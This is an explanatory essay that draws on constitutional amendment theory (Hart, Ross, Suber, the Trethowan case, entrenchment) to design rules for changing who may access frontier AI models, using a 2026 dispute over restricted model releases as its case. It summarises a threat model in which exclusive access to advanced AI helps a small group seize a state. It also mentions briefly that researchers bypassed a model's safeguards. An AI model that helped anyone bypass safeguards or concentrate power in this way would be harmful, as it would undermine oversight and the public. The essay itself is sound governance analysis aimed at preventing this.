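# Constitutional amendment rules as models for changing who may access frontier AI systems

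## What an access policy is and who can change it

Nearly every written constitution includes a procedure for amending it, which is usually harder than passing an ordinary law. An amendment may require a two-thirds vote of the legislature, a referendum, or the agreement of most of the states in a federation. Drafters make amendment difficult because people who hold power under a set of rules often have reasons to loosen them, and a demanding procedure makes it harder for them to do so on their own. The companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar problem, because the people bound by their rules on who may use the models can often rewrite those rules. Constitutional amendment has a long record of successes and failures, so it is a reasonable place to look for procedures that an AI developer could borrow.

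A frontier AI system is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The Congressional Research Service's briefing *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) defines frontier models as the most advanced foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on large datasets. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that the boundary moves because models are always compared with the best of the day. The term also has to cover unreleased models, because developers use new models internally for months before releasing them, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar noted in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

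An access policy is a set of rules on who may use a model, which version they may use, which safeguards apply, and who may access the model's weights. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests and using classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block harmful output. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model on computers the developer can't monitor, and can often train away its safeguards.

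The policy has to cover people with very different needs. Employees often have the widest access, since many work with "helpful-only" models, which have few guardrails. Customers get a version with more guardrails, sometimes with different tiers of access. Outside evaluators need deep access for a short time to find weak points before a release. Governments both test and use models.

An access policy needs to specify the version of a model as well as the model itself. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners, for defensive cybersecurity. A rule that named only the underlying model would not distinguish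 between them. The policy also needs rules for internal use, because an employee who runs a model without safeguards on the company's servers can use its full capability without copying any weights or serving a customer.

An "AI constitution", a document describing a model's intended behaviour, is a different thing from an access policy, which governs people.

### Three levels of change

An access decision grants or refuses one person or organisation access under the existing access policy. For example, if a hospital network asks for a version of a model with fewer cyber safeguards, a reviewer compares the request with the written criteria and approves or refuses it without changing the policy.

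A change to an access rule alters the criteria themselves. For example, the developer might open that version to every hospital or drop the requirement that a second person sign off.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a rule on who may change other rules a "rule of change." Amending this rule in an access policy alters who may rewrite the access criteria, or how. For example, a company's board might take that power away from a committee, or cut the number of votes needed from five to four. The change is easy to overlook because nobody immediately gains or loses access, but every later access rule depends on it.

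An access decision can be hard to distinguish from a rule change, because a series of individual exceptions can add up to a new rule that nobody adopted. A workable test is whether the reviewer applied a criterion that existed before the request came in, which is an access decision, or invented one to fit the applicant, which changes the rule.

### The dispute over Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

Between April and July 2026, the access rules for the strongest American models changed several times, mostly without any published procedure. Anthropic acted first. In April it released Mythos Preview, a model with an advanced ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities, to about 50 partners through a collaboration called Project Glasswing. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic gave that ability as its reason for the limit. Anthropic set this rule alone and picked the partners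 itself. On the day of the announcement, a small group of unauthorised users in a private online forum gained access to Mythos, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports.

Anthropic then planned to add about 70 organisations, for a total near 120. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that the White House told the company it objected. Officials feared misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve that many organisations without slowing the government's own work with the model, which the National Security Agency was already using. Anthropic replied, in a statement carried by Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was talking with the government about adding more parties. An official speaking anonymously had described the objection, and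 neither report mentioned any legal instrument behind it. Nothing had changed on paper, but Anthropic was now discussing its next partners with the White House.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models before release. Companies would submit a model for up to 30 days, a limit that lobbying had reportedly reduced from 90, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted by the Center for American Progress).

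Ten days later the government used a different power, export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user of both models. Both the Commerce Department and Anthropic therefore changed access rules that evening.

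The grounds for the directive remained in dispute. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that it gave the same tasks to weaker models, both its own and other companies', and that they also succeeded. This claim comes from the company under restriction, but it has some outside support. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook's parent company, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action. Anthropic did not object to government control as such, but it wanted the power to block unsafe releases to be governed by a statutory process with clear and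 transparent rules, and it said that the directive had followed no such process.

On 26 June the government approved a limited return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations. The same day, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only as a limited preview. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked for this. It describes the request as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

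The government's request was weaker than an order, and accounts differ on what OpenAI had accepted. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) refers to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". In Fortune that day, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that the government had to clear customers first, and attributed this to the company. Under the Fortune account, the government could veto customers rather than only be told who they were. AsiaOne also describes approval, for roughly 20 customers whom OpenAI had not named. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, described the procedure as "No law. No process. No oversight."

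Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls by letter on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also promised government partners expanded early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department kept the power to revoke access. OpenAI's restriction ended similarly. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a source confirmed on 7 July that the administration had approved a broad launch. OpenAI said the same, according to Fortune (2026), and released the models to the public on 9 July.

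On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to decide which companies could have the newest models. One said future rollouts would need explicit government approval of the partners involved. A new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies. The White House had presented Gold Eagle as a way to find and fix cyber vulnerabilities with the private sector. A White House official denied that the administration gives approvals and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

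The two accounts are less opposed than they sound. The official was describing the legal form, and the executive order does make participation voluntary, while CNBC's sources were describing what companies would have to do. Since 12 June every developer had known that the Commerce Department could cut off foreign users' access to a model in one evening by sending a letter, which gave them reason to doubt that a White House request was optional. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, concludes that the scheme is licensing in all but name. It also notes that the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it, which is hard to reconcile with a purely voluntary arrangement that companies can weigh on its merits.

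The three levels clarify what was at stake in July. A government veto over each new partner is a new access rule because it adds an approver to access decisions. A veto over the move from limited preview to general release goes further because that move changes the access rule itself, so whoever must consent to it shares power under the rule of change. OpenAI waited for such consent in July. The White House and CNBC's sources disagree about whether it had to, and outsiders cannot settle the question without a published text.

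### The argument against exclusive access

In most of this dispute, companies and governments outside the developer gained and lost access, while the people who run a developer never had to apply for it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in the Forethought report that exclusive access to very advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. They have in mind heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI developers.

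Their argument starts from AI systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. They estimate that by 2030 a developer could afford to run millions or billions of copies of such a system, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain.

They then argue that access to the best systems will concentrate in fewer developers, and in fewer people within each one. Rising training costs will leave fewer developers at the frontier. The first developer to automate AI research could pull far ahead, and a government might merge the remaining projects into one. As the systems become more dangerous, developers will have good reason to tighten restrictions on internal use, and ordinary staff may lose full access. A chief executive may escape those restrictions by demanding unmonitored use, citing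 productivity or legal liability, and a head of state can cite national security. Automation then removes the other users, because researchers replaced by AI systems no longer need the model for their work.

The argument also depends on developers being able to conceal their models' capabilities. When the report appeared in April 2025, Forethought found no requirement that developers publicly disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. A small group could therefore have far more capable AI than anyone else knew about.

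Finally, sole access to such systems could help a group seize power. A conventional coup needs soldiers and officials, any of whom may reveal the plot or refuse to take part. A group that alone controlled these systems could use them to develop weapons without human staff, break into military systems, or search for legal weak points in a constitution's safeguards. If everyone had the same tools, rivals could keep one another in check, and a takeover would still be hard.

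Safety restrictions contribute to this concentration. A policy that keeps dangerous capabilities from the public but exempts the executives creates the gap the argument depends on. A government that picks the users can create one too. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other's. Giving everyone full access would close the gap, but it would also give criminals tools for cyberattacks, which Anthropic was trying to prevent in April.

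The argument's weakest premise is that the gap will be large and lasting. CNBC reported in July that Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 and had beaten the American models on at least one independent benchmark. That was about five weeks after Fable 5's release. If rivals follow this closely, no executive will be the only one with a decisive tool for long. A defender of the argument can answer that Kimi K3 caught up with released products, whereas the danger lies in internal models that outsiders cannot measure. The gap may also widen once AI speeds up AI research. This reply is fair, but it shows only that public benchmarks cannot rule out a large gap and gives no reason to expect one.

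Forethought acknowledged that its scenarios needed AI much more advanced than anything available in April 2025. AI has since become much better at cyber offence. Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. But cyber offence is only one field among several, and even there the model does not surpass the top experts.

The conclusion depends on a condition that nobody can yet reliably quantify. It still matters for access policy because the rules would have to be in place before such a gap opened. A leader who already had sole use of a system like this would be well placed to rewrite the rule against sole use. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar concede that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards they propose on the way to taking power.

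### The example developer

A fictional AI company, the example developer, makes it possible to trace such a rewriting step by step. Its access policy has four rules.

- **Rule A.** Nobody grants access to themselves.
- **Rule B.** Access to weights, or to a version without safeguards, needs two approvers from different reporting lines.
- **Rule C.** The company logs every grant of access, and an outside auditor can read the log.
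- **Rule D.** The product team sets customer tiers.

A seven-member policy committee can change any rule with four votes. The rules bind committee members as they bind everyone else at the company.

Rule A stops an executive from signing his own request. Rule B stops him from relying on a loyal subordinate's approval alone, because the other approver must answer to a different chain of managers. Both chains end at the chief executive, who can still get a request approved by pressuring both approvers. Rule C matters most in that case because, although it prevents nothing, it lets someone outside the company see what happened. Six companies that had signed a White House accord on AI, including OpenAI and Anthropic, took a step in this direction on 3 December 2026, when they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers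 of AI accord on Thursday*. However, that auditor is to monitor the safety of models, which is different from reading a log of who received access.

Rule D, by contrast, covers ordinary commercial choices, such as which subscribers get a faster model, and a company may want to revise those every few weeks. It also gives the product team a small rule-making power, since the team can change customers' access by moving a feature from one tier to another without a committee vote. Adjusting a subscription plan wouldn't help anyone seize a state, yet the committee needs the same four votes to amend Rule D as to amend Rule B.

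All three levels of change appear at this company. When two approvers let a security engineer test a model without safeguards, they make an access decision. When the committee changes Rule B to require only one approver, it changes an access rule. A vote to raise the number of votes required for future changes from four to five would change the rule of change.

Now suppose the chief executive wants access to an internal model without safeguards, with no second person involved. Rules A and B forbid it. Four members of the committee vote on Monday to suspend both rules. The chief executive gives himself access on Tuesday, and on Wednesday the same four members vote the rules back in. Nobody has broken a rule. Tuesday's grant appears in the log if the four left Rule C in force, but they had the votes to suspend that rule too. If the chief executive sits on the committee, he needs to persuade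 three colleagues.

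## Rules about changing rules, and whether they can change themselves

The chief executive of the example developer could exempt himself from Rules A and B because four votes could change any rule. The developer could require more votes to change the most important rules, such as six of seven for Rule B, which requires two approvers. This works only if four members cannot first vote to lower that threshold. Whether a rule about changing rules can apply to itself is an old problem in legal philosophy. The philosopher Peter Suber (1990) examined it in American law and several other English-speaking legal systems in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment*. Most of the debate uses terms from H. L. A. Hart.

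### Hart's two kinds of rule

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart distinguished primary rules from secondary rules. Primary rules impose duties, such as paying taxes, on people whether they want them or not. Secondary rules confer private powers, such as the power to make a will, and public powers, by settling who may make, change and apply the primary rules.

Hart imagined a society that had only primary rules. A small community might live this way, but he saw three defects in the arrangement. Its members would be uncertain about their duties, because nothing would settle a disagreement over whether a custom exists or which of two conflicting customs prevails. The rules would be static, since nobody would have the power to repeal a custom that was no longer useful. Enforcement would be inefficient, because nobody could rule with authority that a person had broken a custom, and victims would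 have to punish offenders themselves.

A different secondary rule corrects each defect. A rule of recognition ends the uncertainty by settling what counts as a rule and which rule prevails in a conflict. A rule of change lets someone repeal or replace an outdated custom. A rule of adjudication gives someone the authority to decide whether a person has broken a rule. Suber recounts in *The Dilemma*, a chapter of his book, that Hart thought introducing secondary rules was as important to society as the invention of the wheel.

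At the example developer, Rules A and B are primary rules, because they impose duties on anyone who grants access. The committee's power to amend with four votes is a rule of change. The developer has no rule of adjudication, because nobody has the authority to declare a grant void, although its outside auditor can read the log of grants. The developer also has no stated rule of recognition, which becomes a problem only when two records of the rules conflict.

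Hart also had to explain what makes the rule of recognition itself binding. Suppose a driver asks why she must pay a parking fine. The council made the parking rule under a power that parliament gave it by statute. If she then asks why parliament's statutes count as law, a lawyer might cite a still earlier law, but this can't go on forever. Suber argues in *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change* that if every valid law had to come from an earlier valid law, each would need an infinite series of laws before it. No law has one, so no law would be valid.

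Hart answered that the chain ends in a practice. Judges and other officials treat parliament's statutes as law and criticise colleagues who don't. Most citizens can be unaware of the rule of recognition, or not care about it, without weakening it. Hart applied the same idea to courts that decide a basic constitutional question for the first time. They may have no prior authority to decide it, but they acquire that authority afterwards if everyone accepts the ruling.

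Acceptance in this sense means more than giving in to a threat. When OpenAI waited for government consent in July 2026, it could have been doing either. If its managers regarded the government's consent as a standard they ought to meet, a new rule was forming, even without a published text. If they only feared an export-control letter like the one Anthropic had received, they obeyed without accepting a rule, and the arrangement would end once they no longer feared such a letter.

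### When the policy, the minutes and the software disagree

Companies keep their rules in several places. Suppose the example developer's written policy requires two approvers for access to weights. The minutes of a March board meeting record a decision to let the head of security approve access alone during an emergency. The permission system, the software that opens or blocks the files, is set to release the weights when any one of thirty administrators approves. In April an engineer asks which of these is the rule.

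Hart's method is to watch what access administrators do when they notice the mismatch. If they correct the software setting to match the policy, the policy ranks above the software. If someone edits the policy "to reflect current practice", the software ranks above the policy, and whoever configures it has been making rules without permission. If everyone defers to the minutes, the board's recorded decisions rank highest. If the staff have no settled habit, the company faces the uncertainty Hart described, and an executive can pick whichever record suits him.

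Unlike a state, a company is not at the top of its own legal hierarchy, because company law gives the board its powers. A judge asked to settle the question would give far more weight to the company's charter and the board's resolutions than to software settings. But a judge becomes involved only if somebody sues, and by then someone may have copied the weights.

The other difference is that software applies its settings whether or not anyone accepts them. A state that wants to enforce an irregular order needs clerks, police officers and judges to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. Once an administrator changes the setting, it takes effect without anyone else's cooperation. The administrators are therefore in the position of Hart's officials, even if they rank far below the committee in the company. A clause ranking the three records in advance would help, but only if the administrators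 followed it.

### Ross's puzzle

Hart never said in *The Concept of Law* whether a rule of change can apply to itself. The Danish jurist Alf Ross argued that it can't. He gave his fullest argument in "On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law" (1969), using Article 88, the Danish constitution's amendment rule.

*A Fossilised Constitution?* (Afonso da Silva, 2004) reconstructs how Ross reached the puzzle. Every rule-making authority gets its power from a rule of competence, which a higher authority issued under its own rule of competence. This chain must end somewhere, and in Denmark it ends at Article 88. No higher authority can amend Article 88, so either it can be amended by its own procedure, or there is no legal procedure for changing it and a new article can replace it only by winning acceptance. Ross thought obvious facts ruled out the second possibility, since Danes believe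 they may amend Article 88 by its own procedure, and their politicians and courts would treat any other route as illegal. But he also thought it was incoherent for Article 88 to be amended by its own procedure.

The example developer's committee can stand in for Denmark. Suppose four members vote to raise the number of votes needed for any change from four to five. Ross would model the vote as a deduction:

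1. A rule change is valid if, and only if, at least four members vote for it.
2. At least four members have voted for the following change: "A rule change is valid if, and only if, at least five members vote for it."
3. Therefore, a rule change is valid if, and only if, at least five members vote for it.

A later proposal that gets exactly four votes would be valid under line 1 but invalid under line 3, so the conclusion contradicts a premise. Lines 1 and 2 are consistent, and a conclusion validly deduced from consistent premises cannot contradict any of them, so the deduction fails.

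A failed deduction matters legally only if legal change works by deduction. Ross assumed that it does. On his view, a new norm gets its validity from the norm that authorised it, and no norm can validate another that conflicts with it. If he is right, the committee's vote changed nothing, and a vote to lower the number to three would have changed nothing either.

Ross illustrated the point with a family. A son must obey his father in everything, and one day the father orders him to stop obeying. If the son's freedom rests on that order, he is still under his father's authority, because his father could end his freedom with another order.

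Ross also objected that self-reference is meaningless. Anyone who tries to spell out what "this very statement" refers to in "This very statement is false" has to repeat the phrase, and then spell it out again, without end. An amendment clause that covers itself seems to have the same fault. Hart replied that a clause such as "Nothing in this section shall be amended, including this section" also refers to other things, and so has definite content. According to Suber's *Self-Application*, Ross then narrowed his objection to sentences that refer only to themselves. Every real amendment clause also refers to the rest of its constitution, so only the argument from contradiction still counts against self-amendment.

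American practice does not support the idea that self-amendment is impossible. Suber counted 47 states that had changed the amendment clauses of their constitutions, some more than once. He found no court that had struck down such a change and no litigant who had called one contradictory, although opponents had a strong incentive to make that argument. Article V, the amendment clause of the federal constitution, has never changed. Why the state changes are valid is still disputed, and the answer affects what can protect a voting threshold.

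### Ross's solution and the replies

Ross avoided the conclusion that all these amendments were void by denying that Article 88 was the highest norm. He placed an unstated norm above it, which requires people to obey the authority set up by Article 88 "until this authority itself points out a successor", then to obey the successor until it names another, and so on indefinitely. He compared this to parents who tell their children to obey a babysitter, and to obey whomever she names if she has to leave. The babysitter's choice doesn't contradict the parents' instruction, because the instruction provided for it. Similarly, a new Article 88 gets its validity from the unstated norm, which never changes, rather than from the article it replaces.

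This solution requires believing in a law that nobody enacted and nobody can repeal. Afonso da Silva objects that Ross gave no reason to prefer his wording of the unstated norm to any other, such as one that requires the approval of the richest person in the country. Norbert Hoerster, replying to Ross in 1972, imagined settlers on a desert island whose descendants replace their amendment clause about once a generation for a hundred generations. A norm from the founding would be irrelevant to the next generation, who would care only whether people accept the current clause. Suber calls the unstated norm "comical and unscientific" and argues that a contradiction may be a good reason to create such a rule but is no evidence that the rule already exists.

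Ross's norm would also be useless to anyone who wanted to protect a voting threshold, since it validates whatever successor the current authority chooses.

Most of Ross's critics replied that the old and new rules apply at different times. Hart argued in 1964, in reply to an earlier version of the puzzle, that the original procedure applies until the new one replaces it, so the two never conflict. Joseph Raz and Hoerster made similar arguments in 1972. At the example developer, four votes are enough until the committee makes its change, and five are needed afterwards. If lines 1 and 3 included dates, they would no longer contradict each other.

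Ross had anticipated this reply. He agreed that the two clauses are never in force together, so they don't legally contradict each other. But he argued that their contents still contradict each other logically, whatever their dates, and that this is why the new clause displaces the old one. Suber, in *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, thinks Ross is right about this and adds a problem from the legal philosopher John Finnis. Once the committee has replaced the four-vote rule, the five-vote rule seems to lose its support, because a deduction no longer proves its conclusion when someone withdraws a premise. Defenders of the reply must therefore either hold that a repealed rule can go on supporting its successor, which Finnis called "transtemporal validation", or deny that legislation is deduction.

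Hart doubted that a principle about deduction had any bearing on legislatures, which make new rules rather than infer them from old ones. Accepting his view seems to give up little. Passing a rule is an event, and the procedure in force at the time explains why it had legal effect. The rule can stay valid after that procedure changes, just as a marriage stays valid after the registrar who performed it retires. *Modelling Fundamental Legal Change* (2015) similarly argues that self-reference in legal change represents a dimension of time that basic formal logic leaves out. Even Suber expects that a logic that includes dates could remove the contradiction, although in 1990 logicians had only sketched one for legal rules.

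The reply from time explains how authority can pass from one amendment clause to the next, but not where the earliest clause got its authority. Suber explains this with what he calls the acceptance model, which he builds from Hart's book. On this model, a new amendment clause is law because the people and their officials accept it as law. He compares it to a contract with a clause forbidding revocation. The parties can still cancel the contract and sign another, because its authority came from their agreement. If officials follow the old clause when they change it, their acceptance outweighs any contradiction that logicians find in the result. If they ignore the old clause, acceptance can validate the new one directly.

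The acceptance model does not firmly separate lawful changes from successful ones. Suber acknowledges that it "blurs the distinction between law and history". An amendment that broke every procedural rule becomes law once officials accept it, and one that followed every rule can cease to be law if they abandon it. He adds that officials are much less likely to accept a change that skipped the procedure, so procedure still matters, but only because it influences what people accept.

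Suber also describes a procedural model, which avoids that drawback. In this model, a change is valid if it followed a valid procedure, even if the outcome contradicts the rule that authorised it. Most committee secretaries would probably describe rule changes this way. But the model does not explain why the procedure was valid, and anyone who tries to explain that has to appeal to acceptance again.

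Afonso da Silva rejects self-amendment altogether. He argues that the body that amends a constitution can't redefine its own power, because that power came from those who made the constitution, just as a president can't enlarge his own powers even where the constitution doesn't expressly forbid it. Whether such an amendment makes later changes easier or harder, he holds that it breaks the chain of validity and begins a new constitution, even if parliament and the courts accept the result. His position is consistent, but it seems to imply that dozens of uncontroversial American state amendments were usurpations.

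These writers disagree about what makes a changed amendment clause valid, but none of them denies that it takes effect if officials accept it. The developer therefore can't rely on logic to protect its voting threshold.

### The two-step change

Suppose the example developer decides after all to protect Rule B. It adds a sentence to the policy's section on voting: "Changes to Rule B need six votes." Changes to anything else in the policy, including the section on voting, still need four. The members who worry about security are pleased, because any two of them can now block a change to Rule B.

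Later, four members want to abolish Rule B and three want to keep it. A motion to repeal it fails because it gets four votes and needs six. The four then move to replace the word "six" with "four" in the new sentence. That is an ordinary change to the part on voting, so it passes four to three. The same afternoon they repeal Rule B, again four to three.

Every vote followed the rules in force at the time. The blocking minority for Rule B, the smallest number of members who can stop a change to it, rose from two to four before anyone voted on Rule B itself. Four votes had always been enough to change Rule B, because four members could first delete the six-vote requirement. At most, the requirement made them pass an extra motion.

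Suber states in *Omnipotence and Immutability* that if people can change the rule of change, they may be able to extend it to every rule in the system, including those it could not apply to before.

Brazilian lawyers have argued about this move, which they call "double amendment". Article 60 of Brazil's constitution forbids amendments aimed at abolishing any item on a list that includes the federal form of the state and the separation of powers, but the list does not include Article 60 itself. In 1995 the jurist Ferreira Filho concluded that Congress could first delete federalism from the list and then abolish federalism. He reasoned that the drafters would have said so if they had wanted to protect the list itself.

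Afonso da Silva replies that the drafters' silence proves little, since nobody needs to forbid what is already impossible. He remarks that other constitutions offer arguments "for all tastes". The German state of Hesse's constitution expressly protects its own amendment procedure, while Brazil's 1934 constitution expressly allowed changes to its procedure. He bases his own case on the view that the amending body can't redefine its powers. If he is right, both of Ferreira Filho's steps are illegal. But a legislature with the votes may take them anyway, as El Salvador's did in 2025, and the courts may let the result stand. A company writing its policy from scratch can avoid this dispute by making the protection explicit.

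### Double entrenchment and the Trethowan case

Double entrenchment solves this by protecting both a rule and the provision that makes the rule hard to change. The developer could write, "Rule B and this sentence may be changed only with six votes." A motion to replace "six" with "four" would then need six votes, so any two members could defeat it. No further sentence is needed to protect this one, because it also applies to itself. Suber calls such wording self-entrenchment in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*.

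Six members could still repeal Rule B, along with the sentence that protects it, so the rule would not be permanent. Suber argues that law can function with paradoxes but not with rules that nobody may ever change. A threshold that a committee can realistically reach avoids this objection.

The best-known court test of double entrenchment comes from New South Wales, where an earlier form of protection had already failed. The colony's 1855 constitution required special majorities for certain changes to the upper house of its parliament. But the British statute that brought the constitution into force also let the colony's legislature repeal those requirements, which it did in 1857. The Privy Council's *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932) recounts this history.

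In 1929 the parliament of New South Wales, by then an Australian state, tried again and drafted more carefully. A new section 7A provided that the upper house, the Legislative Council, could not be abolished unless voters approved the bill in a referendum held at least two months after both houses had passed it. Subsection 6 extended these requirements to any bill "for the repeal or amendment of this section".

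In the next parliament, the government introduced bills to repeal section 7A and abolish the Council. Both bills were before parliament in December 1930, and both houses, including the Council itself, eventually passed them. The government didn't intend to hold a referendum on either bill. Two members of the Council sued to stop the ministers from presenting the bills for royal assent, the last step before a bill becomes law.

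The government's lawyer objected mainly to subsection 6, which prevented the two-step change. According to the report of the High Court of Australia's *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v Trethowan* (1931), he conceded that section 7A would have been valid without that subsection, because parliament could then have repealed the section in the ordinary way. He asked, "Can the State Legislature deprive itself of the right to alter its mind?"

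Hart later supplied terms for this disagreement. A parliament has "continuing" omnipotence if it can pass any law at any time, in which case it can never reduce the power of a later parliament. It has "self-embracing" omnipotence if its unlimited power includes the power to limit itself. In these terms, the government argued that the New South Wales parliament had continuing omnipotence.

The government lost in the Supreme Court of New South Wales, then by three judges to two in the High Court, and finally before the Privy Council in London, the highest court of appeal for the British Empire. The Privy Council avoided the general question of whether a parliament can bind itself and relied on a British statute, the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865. That Act gave colonial legislatures full power to make laws about their own constitution, powers and procedure, provided they passed those laws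 in the "manner and form" that existing law required. Section 7A was a valid law about procedure, and its referendum requirement was a matter of manner and form. It was still in force when the government introduced its repeal bill, so that bill needed a referendum too. Without one, the bill would not have become a valid Act even with royal assent.

Double entrenchment therefore worked in New South Wales because a higher law, a statute of the British parliament, required the state parliament to comply with section 7A, which the state parliament had itself created. Ross's puzzle did not arise, since New South Wales was not the highest legal authority.

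The example developer's committee has no such support if it adopts the six-vote sentence on its own authority. A later majority of four could argue, as the government did in 1931, that an earlier committee had no right to bind them. The answer to that argument is stronger if the board created the committee and gave it power to change the policy only in the manner the policy requires. The committee is then in the position of New South Wales, and the board is in that of the British parliament. But the board could change the terms it set for the committee, so the same problem arises with the board.

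The wording also needs care, because four members who can't change Rule B might redefine "weights" in the policy's definitions so that the rule no longer covers the files they want. They might also replace the whole policy with one that has no Rule B. Suber notes that constitutional conventions often change an amendment clause by replacing the constitution that contains it. Section 7A was better protected against such workarounds because it covered any change to the Council's constitution or powers, whichever law the change was in. A developer could likewise require six votes for any change anywhere in the policy that weakens Rule B, though somebody would have to decide what counts as weakening.

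Even a perfectly worded rule works only if people act on it. In the Trethowan case, the ministers refused to promise to hold back the bills, and a judge ordered them to wait. They then fought the case through the courts rather than presenting the bills anyway. If the ministers and the governor had ignored the order, and the police and lower courts had gone along with them, subsection 6 would have protected nothing. In 1960 the Michigan Supreme Court made a similar admission about the obstacle to easy amendment in its state's constitution. Suber records that the court measured the obstacle's security "only by the tradition of the law, our sense of self-restraint".

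At the example developer, the failure would be less noticeable. Four members vote to lower the threshold, and the chair declares the motion carried although it needed six votes. An administrator then changes the setting in the permission system. If the board, the staff and the auditor all let this pass, then on Hart's account the six-vote requirement soon stops being a rule of the company, even if it remains in the written policy.

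Double entrenchment can't prevent this, but it means the four members have to break a written rule in front of three colleagues who voted against them, and an administrator who refuses to change the setting is following the policy. Without it, the four members are acting within the rules, and the administrator is defying a valid decision.

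## Kinds of entrenchment and the reasons for each

The six-vote requirement protects Rule B by requiring more agreement than the committee usually needs. A committee can also make a rule harder to change by requiring its members to wait before they vote, or to state in writing what they are changing and why. These obstacles guard against different mistakes, so a developer that picks the wrong one can slow its committee down without making the rule any safer.

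N. W. Barber's *Why entrench?* (2016) starts from an institution's default rules, which set the quorum, how many times the body must consider and vote on a proposal, and how many office-holders must approve it. A legislature usually follows the same rules whatever the subject. An area of law is entrenched if changing it takes a more arduous process than the default rules require. Barber argues that any such departure needs an explanation, because the designers of the default rules should have had good reasons for them.

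On this definition, entrenchment is relative to how a body normally makes decisions. A two-thirds requirement does not entrench a rule in a club that decides everything by two thirds. The example developer normally decides by four votes, so a rule there is entrenched only if changing it takes more than four votes, or something besides votes.

In *Entrenching and Undercutting* (2015), the legal scholar Adam Perry sets out Barber's three kinds of entrenchment: by form, by time and by expanded voting unit. Stability is a reason that can support any of them, and so is the identity of the state, since a clause that is hard to change can mark what a country stands for. Each of Barber's other reasons favours a particular kind.

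### Form, time and votes

Entrenchment by form requires the institution to express a change in a particular way. This guards against legislators passing a long bill without noticing that one clause removes a protection they care about. In Austria, a constitutional law must be labelled as one and win two thirds of the votes, as Stelzer (2019) explains in *Limited Constitutional Amendment Powers in Austria?* South Africa's constitution, reproduced in ICT Policy Africa's *Chapter 4*, allows a bill that amends it to contain only constitutional amendments and connected matters, so legislators cannot add an amendment to a budget bill.

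The example developer could provide that a motion changes Rule B only if it names the rule and explains why the company no longer needs two approvers. Rule B would then stay in force if a new policy omitted it. But the requirement would barely slow down four members who had already decided to change the rule, because they would only have to write the explanation and vote.

Entrenchment by time requires a period of deliberation, which guards against panic. In South Africa, anyone who intends to introduce a constitutional amendment must publish it at least 30 days beforehand. If the example developer required 30 days between publishing a motion and voting on it, the chief executive who suspended Rules A and B on a Monday could not have had his access on Tuesday. The other three members, the staff and the auditor would have had a month to persuade one of the four or alert the board. They would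 have needed to do so, because a delay gives nobody a veto and a majority willing to wait can still pass its motion.

A mandatory waiting period does harm when a rule needs to be tightened quickly. Suppose somebody steals an approver's password, and the security team wants the committee to require a third approver at once. If every change had to wait 30 days, the weights would be exposed for a month. The developer could avoid this by applying the wait only to changes that loosen a rule.

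Entrenchment by expanded voting unit requires more agreement inside the institution, or the consent of someone outside it. It can protect a group that the majority could otherwise outvote. South Africa's second chamber, the National Council of Provinces, may not pass certain amendments that concern only particular provinces until those provinces' legislatures approve them. A document on the People's Assembly site describes this approval requirement as effectively a veto.

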